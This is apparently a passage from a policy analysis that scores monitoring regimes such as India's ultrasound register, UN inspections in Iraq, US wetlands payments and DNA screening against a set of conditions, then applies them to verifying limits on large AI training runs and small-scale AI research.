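| India's ultrasound register | Partly: blood tests also work | Not met: same scan either way | Partly: dealers report, doctors self-certify | Partly: records exist, seldom compared | Not met: few convictions | Not met: careful forms hide violations | Not met: pocket scanners, blood tests |
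| UN monitoring in Iraq | Partly: missiles more than germs | Partly: with samples and documents | Partly: sellers, not Iraq | Met: suppliers' records | Partly: heavy sanctions, doubtful relief | Partly: Iraq avoided watched machines | Unknown: sanctions limited new equipment |
| US biology grants | Partly: private money will do | Not met: experts disagree | Partly: colleagues can sue | Partly: DNA invoices, few laboratory visits | Partly: large losses, slow enforcement | Unknown: new terms barely started | Partly: benchtop DNA machines |
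| US wetlands rule | Met: payments cover most wetland | Met: drainage is visible | Partly: staff dislike reporting | Partly: photographs underused | Partly: large payments, rare penalties | Met: hard to fake a pond | Met: crops reveal buried pipes |
| US cluster reports and chip subsidies | Partly: smaller clusters are slower | Not met: training resembles other use | Not met: owners report on themselves | Not met: one company writes both reports | Partly: subsidies don't limit training | Unknown: ended within a year | Not met: better chips and algorithms |
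| AI treaty proposals | Partly: large runs, not small research | Partly: needs untested methods | Partly: chipmakers, not hostile states | Partly: sales records miss smuggled chips | Partly: weak for the US and China | Unknown: never tried | Not met: algorithms need fewer chips |

The scores for US chips apply mostly to the cluster reports. The CHIPS Act's limit on building factories in China would score higher, because a new factory is hard to hide and a company that broke the limit could have to repay its whole award.

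### Where the cases disagree

India has the best evidence that a ban reduced the banned act, although its register fully meets none of the conditions. This suggests that the conditions do not decide whether a ban works. One explanation is that many doctors stopped offering sex tests once doing so became a crime, whether or not anyone read their forms. The remaining tests would have become more expensive and harder to find. This would fit the finding that the ban mainly affected poorer families, although the studies did not measure prices.

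Iraq was the reverse case. It had the strongest second source and no stockpile of banned weapons by the end, but the governments that went to war did not believe the monitoring. The conditions are therefore a better guide to whether officials can believe the reports than to whether people will obey the ban.

The wetlands rule meets the most conditions, and farmers have drained little land under it. This is weak evidence for the theory, because USDA rarely penalised anyone and many wetlands were not worth draining. The companion rule on soil erosion provides better evidence that the payments changed what farmers did.

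The conditions can also work against each other. A larger penalty should deter more violations, but officials may become less willing to impose it, which can cancel the added deterrence. Officials seem to have become less willing after Congress abolished most of the smaller penalties for farmers.

### Combining reports with funding conditions

Combining equipment reports with funding conditions seems natural, because the reports give officials information and the conditions give people a reason to comply. The results depend on how a government combines them.

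The US rule on synthetic DNA is a promising design. It requires grantees to buy from companies that screen orders, so a third party can see what they want and refuse to supply it. Aerial photographs could do something similar for wetlands by providing evidence that the payments don't.

Florida's combination is weaker because the grant depends on filing a report, not on the report's accuracy. A better rule would let an airport keep its money when it honestly reports a suspicious plane or makes a reasonable mistake, and would withhold money when inspectors could prove that a "No" was false. If reporting a problem costs the reporter money, increasing the amount at stake will produce more reports of no problem, whether or not problems exist.

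Combining two methods helps most when they miss different people. Suppose an equipment register covers 70% of violators and a funding condition covers 60%. If being missed by one method is unrelated to being missed by the other, only 12% of violators escape both. But the same violators may escape both methods, in which case the share could be as high as 30%. A private laboratory with its own old DNA machine, for example, needs neither a federal grant nor a supplier that screens orders. A wealthy AI developer with its own chips and no subsidies is in much the same position.

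### Deterrence and false assurance

A weak proxy may still be useful. Even a small chance of detection can deter a violator who has enough to lose, and the Danish letters suggest that people respond to the threat of an audit before one takes place. A flag can also start an inquiry without proving anything. Iraq's order for aluminium tubes was ambiguous evidence of a nuclear programme, but it gave inspectors a good reason to visit the rocket factory.

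The main objection is that clean reports can make officials too confident. Suppose an official thinks a proxy detects 90% of violations when it really detects 20%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of sites are breaking the ban, he will think a site with a clean report has about a 1% chance of being a violator. The real chance is almost 9%, only slightly below the original 10%, but he may cancel an inspection that would have caught a violation.

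This happened to UNSCOM, which had to withdraw favourable findings based on Iraq's declarations, and to USDA, which reported near-perfect compliance from poor checks. NIPP's complaint about arms control describes a related danger that better monitoring would not fix, in which officials see the violations and say nothing.

Clean reports don't always create false assurance. Florida's airports filed clean reports, yet public complaints increased. A separate problem from false assurance is that people who distrust the reporter may ignore even a good report.

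Deterrence depends on what violators believe about the proxy. They may fear an untested system at first, but anyone who manages to hide equipment from it will learn how weak it is, probably before the officials do. A weak proxy is therefore easiest to defend when it is cheap, when a flag leads to a proper investigation, and when a clean report doesn't replace any other check. Lifting sanctions or ending inspections mainly because of such a proxy would be hard to justify.

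### Large training runs and small experiments

A chip register would have to deal with both large training runs, which need thousands of chips or a long wait, and the development of new algorithms, which researchers can often do with a handful of chips.

| Condition | Large training runs | Small-scale research |
|---|---|---|
| Act needs the equipment | Mostly met: thousands of chips | Not met: a few chips can be enough |
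| Uses look different | Partly: with usage data or slower connections | Not met: resembles ordinary computing |
| Reporter sees and tells | Partly: chipmakers and cloud providers | Not met: perhaps only colleagues know |
| Second source | Partly: sales, power use, satellite images | Not met: few independent records |
| Money outweighs gain | Unknown: the expected gain could be huge | Unknown: depends on the researcher |
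| Survives being judged | Partly: splitting a run slows it down | Not met: easy to stay below the limit |
| Technology stays put | Not met: runs need fewer chips each year | Not met: even less equipment may do |

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI because they expect military and civilian systems to look alike, and both to become so common that no country will let a rival examine them. That would put AI in the dead zone, where they call the obstacles insurmountable. But they were writing about weapons and left out components such as microprocessors, so their 29 cases don't directly test a chip register.

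Vaynman and Volpe's theory still implies a serious problem for monitoring AI training. Inspectors can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but to learn what the chips are computing they may need access to trade secrets, customers' data or military work. Supporters of an AI treaty often cite nuclear inspections as a model, but Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted those because nuclear facilities stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When West Germany worried in 1967 that some inspectors would be Soviet spies, its concern was for its nuclear technology, not its other industries. A large data centre, by contrast, may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies.

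Missile limits became easier to agree on once missiles looked different from space rockets. Slowing the connections between chips that only run finished models could similarly distinguish them from chips used for training, at least while large-scale training needs fast connections. Inspectors could then check the cables and network equipment without learning much else, just as the sensor at the missile factory revealed little beyond the type of missile.

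Small experiments have no similar fix. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when governments can't control a technology, they could watch for harmful behaviour instead, but acknowledge that this means responding after the damage is done. AI research may allow a slightly earlier response. A researcher who finds a better algorithm on eight chips may still need a large cluster to build a dangerous model with it, and officials could look for that cluster. But if computing needs keep falling at the same rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 in four years, and intelligence agencies would struggle to find a cluster that small.
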